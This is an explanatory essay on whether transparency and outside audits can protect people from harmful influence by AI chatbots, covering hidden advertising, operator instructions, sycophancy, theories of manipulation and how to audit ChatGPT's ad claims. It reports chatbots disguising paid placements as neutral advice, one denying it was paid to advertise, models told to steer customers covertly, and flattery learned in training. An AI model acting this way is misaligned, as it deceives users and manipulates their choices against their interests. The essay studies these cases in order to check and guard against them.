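# Transparency and outside scrutiny as a defence against harmful influence by AI systems

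## What harmful influence is, and who can look for it

People ask AI chatbots about their health, their money, what to buy and whom to vote for, and the answers can change what they do. The companies that make the chatbots can bias those answers without telling anyone. One proposed defence is transparency and outside scrutiny, in which developers publish how they build and instruct their systems, and people who do not work for them test how the systems behave.

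A defence against harmful influence has to cover cases where users can't tell that a chatbot's advice was paid for. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that works advertisements into its replies, and gave it to people who did not know that it carried any (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024). *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the work, gives an example in which the user wants a routine to improve diet and exercise, and the sponsored product is MyFitnessPal, a calorie-tracking app. The chatbot presented sponsored content of this kind as an unbiased recommendation, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). The app may suit this user, but nothing in the reply shows whether the chatbot would have recommended it without payment. One participant in the study "couldn't really tell whether it was advertising or not", and when another asked the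 chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, it answered no.

The economics publication ProMarket points out that search engines, influencers and marketplaces used to play separate roles, and shoppers could decide how far to trust each. A conversational assistant combines these roles. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) add that people can scroll past a sponsored search result or block it, whereas in a chat the model that answers the question also chooses the products and writes the sales pitch.

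### What makes influence harmful

Harmful influence is an effect of an AI system on people's beliefs or choices that works against their interests or bypasses their judgement. Someone who buys an overpriced app after reading a slanted comparison has lost money. If a paid placement looks like neutral advice, it bypasses the buyer's judgement even when it leads them to the right app, because they don't know to treat it as an advertisement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction between "outcome harm", a change of belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests, and "process harm", the subversion of the person's reasoning, which it counts as a harm whatever the outcome. Anyone checking a system can look for attempts to bypass reasoning in transcripts, but has to study people to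 find out whether their beliefs or behaviour changed.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own reasoning. It is narrower than persuasion, which also covers giving someone facts and sound arguments and letting them decide. Sources disagree on whether manipulation has to be hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, while the European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. This disagreement matters for transparency because telling people about a technique they cannot resist may not help them.

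An answer can do harm without being false. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays a user's complaint that ChatGPT steered a conversation about sushi towards buying a nutrition programme and included a working link. A fact-checker would find no error in a correct product name, price and link.

European rules already treat harmful manipulation as a distinct risk. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is broader. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it has developers always assess the potential for harmful manipulation, alongside loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

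### Four sources of harmful influence

The most obvious suspect is the developer, the company that trains the model. A developer can deliberately bias its system towards its own products, its owner's politics or a government it wants to please. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative design in chatbots, counts it as a form of disguised advertising when a chatbot promotes its maker's products over competitors'. No one pays for this promotion, so there is no advertiser or contract to trace.

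Third parties can also pay for influence. Most are advertisers, though a political campaign could buy favourable treatment in the same way. OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT by early February 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. Sponsored text can enter an answer as it is generated, or a developer can train it into the model. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) lists removing sponsored content from a model as an open problem.

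An operator is a business that runs a product on someone else's model, such as a shop with its own assistant. Operators write their own instructions, which can include telling the model to persuade. Salvi and colleagues set up such a case without the involvement of the models' developers. They used five leading commercial and open models as shopping assistants for e-books and told them to nudge customers towards a randomly chosen fifth of the catalogue. In one version, they also told the models to hide the nudging.

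The remaining source of harmful influence is training that has this effect without anyone intending it. Developers commonly refine a model by having people rate its answers and then rewarding the kind of answer that people rate highly. People tend to like agreement and praise, so the training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means telling them something wrong or harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this method may reward models for manipulating users. The EU's ban on manipulative practices applies even where nobody meant to manipulate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. But an investigator looking into such a case will find no documents showing intent, because there was none.

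These sources can look identical to the user. A chatbot may keep recommending one brand of running shoe because the developer owns a stake in the brand, the brand paid for the recommendations, the shop running the chatbot wants to clear its stock, or the brand appears often in the model's training text.

### How a chatbot's answer comes about

Knowing what goes into an answer helps to tell the possibilities apart. The main component is a model, a program that uses an enormous set of numbers, called weights, to turn input text into output text. Training sets these weights in stages. First, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Later stages, including the rewards for well-rated answers, adjust them further. A tilt that enters during training is spread across the weights, so nobody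 can read it there as they would read a sentence.

The model is only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. In such a system the model usually works from several pieces of text that the user did not write:

- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user writes anything. It may set the tone, rule out topics or name a product to push. Users do not normally see it.
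- Retrieved pages are search results or entries from a company database that the system looks up and passes to the model along with the question. Whoever chooses or writes those pages has a hand in the answer.
- The user's history may include earlier conversations, or a profile that the system has drawn up from them.

The Michigan advertising chatbot shows how much can happen between a question and its answer. Suppose a user asks for a nine-day itinerary in Seoul. In the system Tang and colleagues describe, a language model first assigns the request to one of 25 broad topics, here travel, and then to one of 576 narrower ones. The software picks one of ten products listed for that topic at random, to imitate the auctions in which advertisers bid for space. The full list held 6,556 products, brands and organisations. A language model also predicts the user's age, sex, interests and personality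 from their past messages. A hidden prompt then combines the product description with this profile and instructs the chatbot to fit the product into its reply unobtrusively. The researchers used OpenAI's ordinary models without changing their weights, so the advertising behaviour came entirely from the text given to the models.

Finding no harmful influence in a model is only weak evidence that the products other companies build on it are free of it too. Checking an operator's system prompt is not enough either, because the operator may be using a model that somebody biased in training.

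### Three kinds of access

Outsiders cannot see most of this when the model is proprietary, meaning that its developer keeps the weights, training data and instructions private. Some developers publish their weights, but the training data may still be private, and the weights do not show what a particular shop has written in its system prompt.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an investigator can have. Black-box access, which any customer has, allows only sending inputs and reading outputs. An investigator with this access can ask the diet question a few hundred times in different wordings and count how often MyFitnessPal comes up compared with its rivals. A lopsided count would reveal a slant, but not whether a payment, an instruction or the training data produced it. An even count is still weaker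 evidence, because there are far too many possible inputs to try, and the slant may appear only for users or questions that the tester did not think of.

White-box access means being able to examine a model's weights and internal activity and run experiments on them. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model flatters people according to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. White-box access also lets the auditor train a small, separate program to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user has identified as conservative or liberal. If no such program can do it, the model probably has no trace of the user's politics to act on, which is better evidence than any number of transcripts without flattery. If the program succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model flatters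 people this way, because a model can register a fact about a user without using it. A failure may also only mean that the auditor's tool was too crude. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

Outside-the-box access covers the records around the model, such as training data, design documents, logs and the developer's own test results. In the Michigan case, an auditor could settle the question in minutes by reading the product list and the hidden prompt, while hundreds of test questions could only suggest an answer. Records can also point to unintended problems. For example, if an auditor learns that an unrepresentative group of people rated the answers during training, they know which biases to test for. This is the access outsiders most need to judge intent, and they depend on the developer or operator for nearly all of it.

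A developer can also give auditors partial access, for instance by letting them run experiments on the weights through a controlled connection that prevents copying.

### Who the outsiders are

Users are the first who can look for harmful influence, because they are there when it happens. But each user sees only their own conversations, so one who gets an odd recommendation has nothing to compare it with. Making such comparisons takes organised work, such as an outside audit, which is a structured test of a stated claim about an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found that academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies all do this kind of work.

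Birhane and colleagues divide these people by whether they have a contract with the company under examination. Academics, reporters and campaigners usually have none. They choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they struggle to get information, and they risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods. Hired evaluators are more likely to get access, but the company typically selects and pays them, and they tend to work towards limiting its liability. Birhane and colleagues therefore class hired firms as "internal" auditors, though a developer may describe them as independent experts. Regulators differ from both groups because the law can entitle them to demand records that a developer would rather keep private.

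### Three routes from openness to protection

Publishing a system prompt or an audit protects people only if it changes what somebody does, which it might do in three ways.

Users may resist influence they can see. If the diet chatbot marked MyFitnessPal as a paid placement, the user could discount the advice or look elsewhere. But this is a lot to expect of a label, because it has to reach users while they are deciding, they have to notice and understand it, and it has to change how they respond.

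Developers may avoid doing things that scrutiny would expose. Casper and colleagues expect that requiring developers to show auditors how a system was made can deter them from taking risks. This doesn't depend on users reading anything, but the developer must believe that someone will discover the harmful influence and that it will lose more from the discovery than it gains from the influence. Deterrence works best against deliberate acts. A company can't refrain from flattery that it doesn't know its model has learned, though the prospect of an audit may prompt it to check.

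Third parties may find abuse and stop it, and they could catch accidents as well as schemes. But finding and stopping are separate jobs that often fall to different people. Audits only produce information, as Diakopoulos (2026) puts it in *Auditing AI Behavior*, and others then have to use it. A university team, for example, can document a slant but has no power to order a correction. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold anyone to account unless institutions give outsiders a real part in the process.

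A disclosure can fail by one of these routes and still work by another. If a shop posts its system prompt on a page deep in its website, hardly any customers will read it. But a journalist might, and the manager who has to approve an instruction such as "steer customers towards the sponsored titles" will know that.

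## Arguments for and against openness as a defence

Much of the hope for openness rests on the claim that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it this way in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. On their account, a manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. In one of their examples, someone gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that a mother is about to visit. Asking outright, or offering to cook in return, would leave the partner free to weigh the request.

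If they are right, the argument for openness has four steps:

1. Manipulation depends on people not noticing an influence on their decisions.
2. People who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide.
3. If a company publishes what it has told its AI system to do, people know about the influence.
4. Publication therefore turns manipulation into ordinary influence, which people can accept or reject.

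One argument for openness is that nobody has to decide which influences are bad. A government could make companies publish the instructions they give their AI systems without deciding what counts as good advice about books or elections.

### From revealed to harmless

Susser and colleagues themselves doubt step 3, at least for the notices that companies usually give. They argue that notifying people of manipulation doesn't neutralise it, because people also need to understand who is manipulating them, how and why. For example, a bookshop might state on its website that its chatbot "may highlight selected titles" without explaining that publishers pay for the highlighting, or that the chatbot adapts its pitch to what customers have said about themselves. A notice that explained all this would run to pages, and hardly any customers would read it. Susser and colleagues use the term "transparency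 paradox" for this problem, in which a notice can't include everything people need to know without overwhelming them.

Their definition also leaves a loophole, because it counts an influence as covert only if the person couldn't easily find out about it. The bookshop could post its system prompt one click away and argue that this makes its steering open, even if no customer ever clicks. Their remarks on notices suggest that they would reject this argument, but then the test is what customers understand, which is much harder to check than what the shop has published.

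Step 2 has a different problem, since people can notice some techniques and still fail to resist them. Susser and colleagues would call open temptation only a failed attempt at manipulation. That may be a sensible way to use the word, but a customer who reads the sponsorship notice and buys the overpriced app anyway has lost as much money as one who never saw the notice.

At best, then, disclosure addresses influence that bypasses people's judgement, but does not reduce the damage to their other interests. Susser and colleagues consider bypassing judgement the deeper harm, because manipulated people no longer understand why they act as they do. Someone who accepts this ranking can count a disclosure as a success even if sales of the overpriced app do not fall.

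### Disclosure as a way of steering people

The philosopher Hao Wang (2022), in *Transparency as Manipulation*, argues that disclosure can itself manipulate. His example is the FICO score, which over 90% of American lenders use to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score and where the data come from.

Klenk (2023) reconstructs the argument in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*. Borrowers learn from the published credit-scoring criteria what raises a score, such as paying bills on time, and they adapt because a good score benefits them. They gradually come to see the criteria as natural and objective standards of responsible behaviour, and stop asking whether the scoring is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders gain disciplined customers who pay interest and are less likely to default. Even if everything in the disclosure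 is true and borrowers understand it fully, it has steered them in a direction that suits the lenders.

Wang calls this manipulation based on what Klenk calls the vulnerability view, which holds that manipulators exploit people's weaknesses for their own ends. Susser and colleagues also write about weaknesses, but they argue that an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, and that exploiting a weakness is a way to keep it hidden. Wang can't require manipulation to be hidden, since the FICO criteria are public.

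Klenk agrees with Wang that disclosure can be manipulative, but thinks the vulnerability view is not enough to establish this. People normally follow norms and treat them as objective, and this often serves them well, so a company that relies on the habit isn't obviously exploiting a weakness. If credit scoring is unfair, it was already unfair before anyone explained it, and secrecy would hardly help borrowers. Exploiting a weakness also isn't always manipulation. A manager who openly threatens to ruin an employee's career exploits a weakness, but most people would call that coercion.

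The point about unfairness matters most. Klenk counts people as harmed only if disclosure leaves them worse off than they already were. A borrower might object to that baseline if she would have campaigned for fairer scoring but the official explanation satisfied her. But neither philosopher offers data on whether such explanations quieten critics, and until someone collects some, we won't know whether the risk Wang describes is common.

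Klenk also raises an objection to the hidden-influence view that applies directly to the four-step argument. If people can undo manipulation by becoming aware of it, the obvious remedy is to educate the victims. That leaves the manipulators free to continue and shifts responsibility to the people they target.

### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk proposes an alternative, the indifference view, which defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect through a method not chosen in order to show people reasons. A politician who puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement because the picture will stir up racial hatred is manipulating voters, since the picture gives them no reason to vote either way. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, adds the harder case of a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes. He thinks she is manipulating people too,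 because she cares only about what works.

The same test applies to companies that explain their algorithms. A company might choose a video over a written explanation because people learn more from videos, and Klenk sees nothing manipulative in that. If it chose the video to make users like the company, or published an explanation to impress regulators, he would call the explanation manipulative, even if it was clear and accurate. Because only the influencer's motives count, a muddled explanation written in good faith would not be manipulative.

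This makes the view an awkward basis for rules, because motives are hard for outsiders to establish and a badly motivated explanation may still inform people well. Klenk accepts in a later reply that such an explanation can be permissible. He also admits that the view is hard to put into practice and might count too many generative AI systems as manipulative. He suggests comparing the method a company chose with the one it would have chosen if it had been trying to reveal reasons. An auditor with access to internal records could sometimes do this. If the bookshop tested two sponsorship notices and kept the one that fewer customers understood, its records would be good evidence of indifference.

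Manipulation may not require human intent. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post by philosophers who work on manipulative machines, imagines an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that people find interesting, and measures interest by viewing time. Although the engineer never intended it, the algorithm ends up showing extremist propaganda alongside gun advertisements, because both sympathisers and horrified viewers keep watching. The philosophers propose that a system's behaviour is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's reasoning and this tendency partly explains why the system behaves that way. The second condition excludes coincidences, such as a stranger who sets off someone's craving for alcohol by resembling their ex-partner, because that effect doesn't explain why the stranger looks as he does.

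Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms select content. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) would therefore stop calling these cases manipulation and instead ask how they affect people's autonomy. Under either proposal, someone checking a chatbot can't conclude that it is harmless just because its instructions are innocent.

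### Franke's objections

Wang reports in a 2023 reply that Ulrik Franke agrees companies can use disclosure to shape behaviour, but thinks people can accept this without condemning it. Plenty of borrowers would want to pay on time even if they knew exactly why lenders encourage it, and no one can examine the origins of every habit.

Wang answers that this is a political question and can't be left to personal taste. In his view, individuals needn't reflect on everything, but a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to. He adds that an unjust system remains unjust even if the people in it are content, and draws a comparison with stories of happy slaves in nineteenth-century America. The comparison assumes what Wang has to prove, because slavery was unjust whatever anyone disclosed about it, whereas the dispute over credit scores is about whether disclosure is itself wrong.

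Franke (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from outside constraints, and positive liberty, which is living as one's "higher self" would choose. Franke thinks critics of manipulative transparency are in effect promoting positive liberty. Berlin warned that an authority can claim to know what people's higher selves want and use that claim to justify controlling them.

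Klenk (2024) replies in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* that, on the indifference view, influencers should give people good information, but the view doesn't prescribe what anyone should believe or want. He also points out that calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether to ban it. This seems a fair defence of his view. Franke's warning applies more strongly to rules that forbid influence "against people's interests", since officials would then have to decide what those interests are. A duty to publish instructions largely avoids this problem, which is a good reason to favour disclosure even if one doubts that it makes influence harmless.

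### What a published system prompt would settle

Suppose the bookshop publishes its whole system prompt, including the line "recommend sponsored titles first". The views differ on how much this achieves.

| View | What makes influence manipulative | What publishing the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | The person is unaware of it and couldn't easily find out | The steering is no longer manipulative for customers who understand who paid, how the chatbot steers them and why |
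| Vulnerability (Wang) | It exploits people's weaknesses for the influencer's benefit | Possibly nothing; customers may come to accept paid recommendations as normal |
| Indifference (Klenk) | The aim of showing people reasons doesn't explain the method | The steering is as manipulative as before, but outsiders gain evidence of the shop's motives |
| No intention needed (Cardiff University) | A tendency to bypass reasoning helps explain the system's behaviour | Very little if the tendency comes from training, since the prompt may not mention it |

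### When the fear of exposure is enough

Deterrence doesn't depend on any of these definitions. Suppose a developer is considering a hidden slant, say towards its own products. If it cares only about the expected result, it refrains when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that outsiders detect the slant and show that it was deliberate, *C* is what exposure would cost, and *G* is what the slant would earn.

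Suppose the slant would earn the developer $10 million (*G*), and exposure would cost it $100 million (*C*) in lost customers, damages and fines. If the chance of detection (*p*) is 30%, the expected cost is $30 million and the developer refrains. If it is 5%, the expected cost is $5 million and the slant is profitable. The break-even chance is 10%, which is *G* divided by *C*.

The chance of detection can easily be as low as 5%, because outsiders have to succeed at several steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that anyone tests for this slant, a 40% chance that the test detects it, and a 25% chance that the testers can then prove intent. The combined chance is 5%. If a new disclosure law encourages more testing and raises the first figure to 80%, the combined chance rises to 8%, and the developer still goes ahead. Letting auditors read internal records might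 do more. If that raised the chance of proving intent from 25% to 75%, the combined chance would reach 15% even without the extra testing, and the slant would no longer be profitable. The alternative is a heavier penalty, but at a 5% chance of detection, exposure would have to cost the developer more than $200 million.

### A conservative case and a democratic one

*AI Transparency*, a March 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes two ways that exposure could cost a company money. Customers can switch to a competitor, and people who were harmed can sue, using other companies' published safeguards to show that the defendant fell short. Neither is certain to work. Customers can only switch if there is a competitor without the same slant, and a lawsuit needs harm that a court will recognise, which is difficult if the harm is that a million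 voters think slightly worse of a candidate.

The Institute's examples show that detection has been haphazard. In 2024 Google's Gemini image generator depicted America's Founding Fathers as black women, and the Institute argues that people noticed the underlying bias only because the pictures contradicted familiar history. A whistleblower leaked Meta's internal rules, which allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after journalists asked about them. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family's lawyers obtained records showing that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Since nobody can count the cases that stayed hidden, a developer can't use these examples to estimate its own chance of detection.

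The Institute wants Congress to make the largest developers publish what values and behaviour they train their systems to have, how they test the systems, and the results. It suspects technology companies of building left-wing bias into their models, but doesn't want the government to prescribe a different political line. It says "the American people deserve to know where the dial is set". It also proposes protecting whistleblowers and perhaps paying them a share of any penalties. That could strengthen deterrence considerably, because an employee may know whether a slant was deliberate when no outside tester could prove it.

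Published documents alone won't deter a developer that is willing to lie in them. The Institute concedes that even the companies that publish give too little detail for anyone to tell whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Someone has to compare the document with the model, and a developer has to face worse consequences for publishing a false document than for publishing none.

European lawmakers make a similar demand, but from a political tradition more comfortable with regulating companies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, treat such transparency as a democratic value and worry that companies will sell it, putting users who can't afford an explanation of how a ranking works at a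 disadvantage. In his reply to Franke, Wang likewise argues that society has a duty to protect people's capacity to deliberate. He wants companies to disclose as much as possible, but thinks that disclosure without attention to power can become "ethics washing", a show of openness that helps companies escape stricter rules.

### Seeing without the power to act

Conservatives and critics of corporate power may agree on what companies should publish and still disagree about what happens after they publish it. The Institute trusts customers and courts to act on the information. In a 2018 critique that Sax and Wang quote, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford say such hopes assume that seeing something creates opportunities and obligations to hold it to account and so to change it. The assumption fails when the people who see a problem can't do anything about it.

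People may learn how a system works and still be unable to avoid it. Borrowers can find out what raises a FICO score, but over 90% of lenders use it, so they would struggle to find one that doesn't. Similarly, an employee may discover that the chatbot her company has chosen favours one supplier and still have to use it.

This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone, but a weaker one to disclosure itself, because the employee can take the published prompt to a journalist or regulator. She would have much less to show them if the company had kept it secret.

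### What developers say openness costs

Developers have some good reasons for keeping things private and some poor ones. A company that has spent heavily on its training methods doesn't want to hand them to competitors, and the Institute allows for this by exempting trade secrets from its proposed incident reports. A developer could show its training methods to auditors in confidence, though the public would then have to take the auditors' word for what they saw. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave, so a developer can disclose at least that much and stay in business. The bookshop's instruction to push sponsored titles may also be worth more to the shop while customers don't know about it, but that is a poor reason to keep it secret.

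The Institute wants developers to publish the results of tests that look for ways to make a model fail, but a detailed list of failures could also help attackers. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing a weakness before they describe it, or by describing the type of failure without the steps that produce it. Publishing commercial and political instructions rarely creates the same risk, since knowing that a chatbot promotes sponsored books doesn't help anyone break into it. A company might reasonably publish those instructions in full and withhold the exact wording of its safeguards. An independent auditor would still need to read the withheld wording, because otherwise the company could hide anything embarrassing by calling it a security matter.

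The objection that needs the most explanation is gaming, in which people use what they know about a system to get a better result than its designers intended. According to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), most firms keep their algorithms opaque and cite this risk. Sax and Wang, drawing on the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, explain that gaming is possible because systems rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants to know. A dating app can't observe whether two people will be happy together, so it uses their ages and interests. Users can easily lie about their age, but it's much harder for them to manipulate the formula that turns the data into a predicted match, because they usually know neither the formula nor all its inputs.

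A disclosure is therefore more dangerous the more easily outsiders can fake what it describes. Publishers may buy reviews if the bookshop reveals that its chatbot favours titles with many five-star reviews, but they have nothing to fake if it reveals that the chatbot favours titles whose publishers have paid. So the gaming objection is weakest against the disclosures that matter most for harmful influence. Even when people adapt to published criteria, the result may be welcome, as when borrowers start paying their bills on time.

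Some companies have weakened the objection by selling, or planning to sell, the knowledge they say is too risky to give away. FICO offers a premium service that shows consumers how different data affect their scores, and Tinder announced a paid coaching service to help users get more matches but later abandoned it. Sax and Wang note that a company selling such help can limit what customers learn, so it doesn't take the same risk as it would by publishing everything. But it has a financial reason to keep the system confusing, because people who already understood it wouldn't pay for an explanation.

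## Turning a suspicion into a claim that can be tested

An auditor can't test the suspicion that a chatbot favours advertisers until they have decided what would count as favouring. They need an outcome to measure, something to compare it with, and enough access to make the comparison. Suppose people suspect that ChatGPT pushes meal-kit companies that advertise on it. A testable version is that, when American users on the free plan ask which meal kit to try, ChatGPT recommends an advertiser more often on accounts that show ads than on accounts that don't. The outcome is the share of answers that recommend an advertiser, and anyone who can open both kinds of account can make the comparison.

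Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a system meets a requirement. In the meal-kit case, the requirement could be

|*a* − *b*| ≤ *m*

where *a* is the share of answers recommending an advertiser on accounts with ads, *b* is the share on accounts without them, and *m* is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate, say two percentage points. The auditor should fix *m* before collecting any answers, because afterwards it is tempting to pick a margin that gives the verdict they expected.

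The auditor also has to choose a starting presumption, which Cen and Alur compare to the burden of proof in court. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the developer does best by handing over as little evidence as possible, because weak evidence won't overturn the presumption. Cen and Alur see this problem in a New York City law on hiring software, which requires "statistically significant" bias audits but doesn't specify the presumption. If the auditor presumes that the system doesn't comply, the developer has a reason to supply evidence. The presumption also affects how to read a clean result, because a statistical test can reject its starting presumption but can't confirm it. An audit that presumed compliance and "found no significant difference" may have been too small to find one.

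### OpenAI's claim about advertising

In *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT"), the announcement of its February 2026 test, OpenAI promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

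Outsiders already check some things about these ads, but not this promise. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examine who sees the ads. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*, reports that a handpicked group of advertisers can get outside "brand safety" checks, which are meant to keep a company's ads from appearing beside unsuitable content. A chatbot could slant every answer in an advertiser's favour and still pass these checks.

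OpenAI's promise breaks down into four narrower claims:

1. Ads are visibly separate from answers.
2. Answers are the same with and without ads.
3. No instruction tells ChatGPT to favour advertisers.
4. Training never rewarded ChatGPT for favouring them.

### Ads visibly separate from answers

Any user who sees ads can check whether they are labelled and appear below the answer, and an auditor can do the same by collecting screenshots from many accounts. OpenAI's *Ad policies* also forbid ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice closely enough to mislead users, so the auditor has a written standard to apply.

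It's harder to say where ChatGPT's answer ends. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad. A promise about ChatGPT's answers presumably doesn't cover what these agents say. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a separate model writes a "neutral" introduction for each ad. The auditor has to decide whether to count that introduction as part of the ad or as something ChatGPT has told the user.

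Users can also miss a label. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites evidence that users often fail to recognise ads inside chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them. OpenAI's ads sit outside the answer, which may make them easier to recognise, but screenshots can't show whether users recognise them. If "visibly separate" means that users can tell the ads from the answer, the auditor needs to study users.

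### The same answers with and without ads

OpenAI has made this claim unusually easy to test. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. An auditor can open free accounts, choose at random which ones go ad-free, and ask the same questions from every account. The random choice matters because people who choose to turn ads off may differ from those who don't, and ChatGPT may answer them differently for that reason. The questions should avoid the tools that ad-free accounts lack.

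To judge whether answers are "the same", the auditor compares how often something happens, such as a recommendation of a particular meal kit. Exact wording can't be the test, because ChatGPT varies its wording, and sometimes its recommendations, when someone repeats a question. Ads are known to reach the model when users press "Ask ChatGPT" on them, and later chats may refer back to the resulting conversation. The auditor should either avoid using that button on test accounts or test its effect separately.

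If the two groups of accounts get the same recommendations, the auditor has good evidence that showing ads on an account doesn't change the answers it gets. But the comparison would miss any slant that affects both groups equally. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to prefer advertisers, for example, ad-free accounts would get the slanted answers too.

To catch that, the auditor could track how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after it starts advertising, and compare the change with that for rivals that never advertise. A cooperative advertiser could make this a proper experiment by switching its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks. But OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* forbid advertisers from reverse engineering any aspect of the advertising services. Switching a campaign on and off may not break that rule, but a cautious company might not take the risk. The experiment would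 also miss a slant that OpenAI had trained into the model before the campaign began.

Answers can also contain ads that OpenAI didn't sell. Many chatbots use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software and data. *Ads for Agents* identified 101,363 online addresses that offer such tools and measured the advertising in the results they return. The model reads these results before it answers, so a chatbot that keeps its own ads in a separate box could still repeat someone else's. An auditor should therefore state whether "ads" means ads that OpenAI sells or any paid content that reaches the model.

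### No instruction to favour advertisers

An operator's instruction to favour a sponsor would probably work if anyone wrote one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. Most of them recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator's instructions gently nudged them towards it. The paper also reports that a short user request for a table defeats the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Auditors like answers that are easy to score, but an auditor who asked for every answer as a table might remove the slant they were looking for.

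OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its responses, and that ChatGPT can't see the ads by default. Users can test the last claim by asking ChatGPT about the ad below an answer. If it describes an ad that nobody shared with it, the claim is false. If it can't describe the ad, users have learned little about whether advertisers influence its responses, because someone could instruct ChatGPT to favour a company without showing it any ad.

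EconoTimes describes the separation in more detail. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, a model nominates candidate ads, and an auction sets their placement and price. This explains how information gets from the conversation to the ad system, but the auditor wants to know whether any gets from the ad system back into the conversation. To find out, they would need outside-the-box access to the system prompts, the code that assembles the model's input, and logs of the complete input for a random sample of conversations.

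### No reward for favouring advertisers

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, argues that ads give a developer a second customer, whose needs may start to shape the product. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model and keeps the one that brings in more advertising revenue. If that version happens to steer people towards shopping, the developer has rewarded that steering without deciding to.

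Facebook made a comparable mistake with its news feed, as Cen and Alur recount. Around 2017 its ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional posts. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect these problems until 2019, and the public learned of them from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone who had read the formula earlier might at least have asked the company to justify it.

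For ChatGPT, the auditor would need the data used to reward answers, the guidelines for the people who rate those answers, and the measures OpenAI uses to choose between versions. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that work on alignment (how well the model serves human interests).

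Even with full access, an auditor could not confirm that something "never" happened, because records may be incomplete. A narrower claim would be that no reward, rating guideline or release decision in the past year used advertising revenue or a company's status as an advertiser. An auditor could check that claim against documents and interview the people who made the decisions.

### How much access an audit needs

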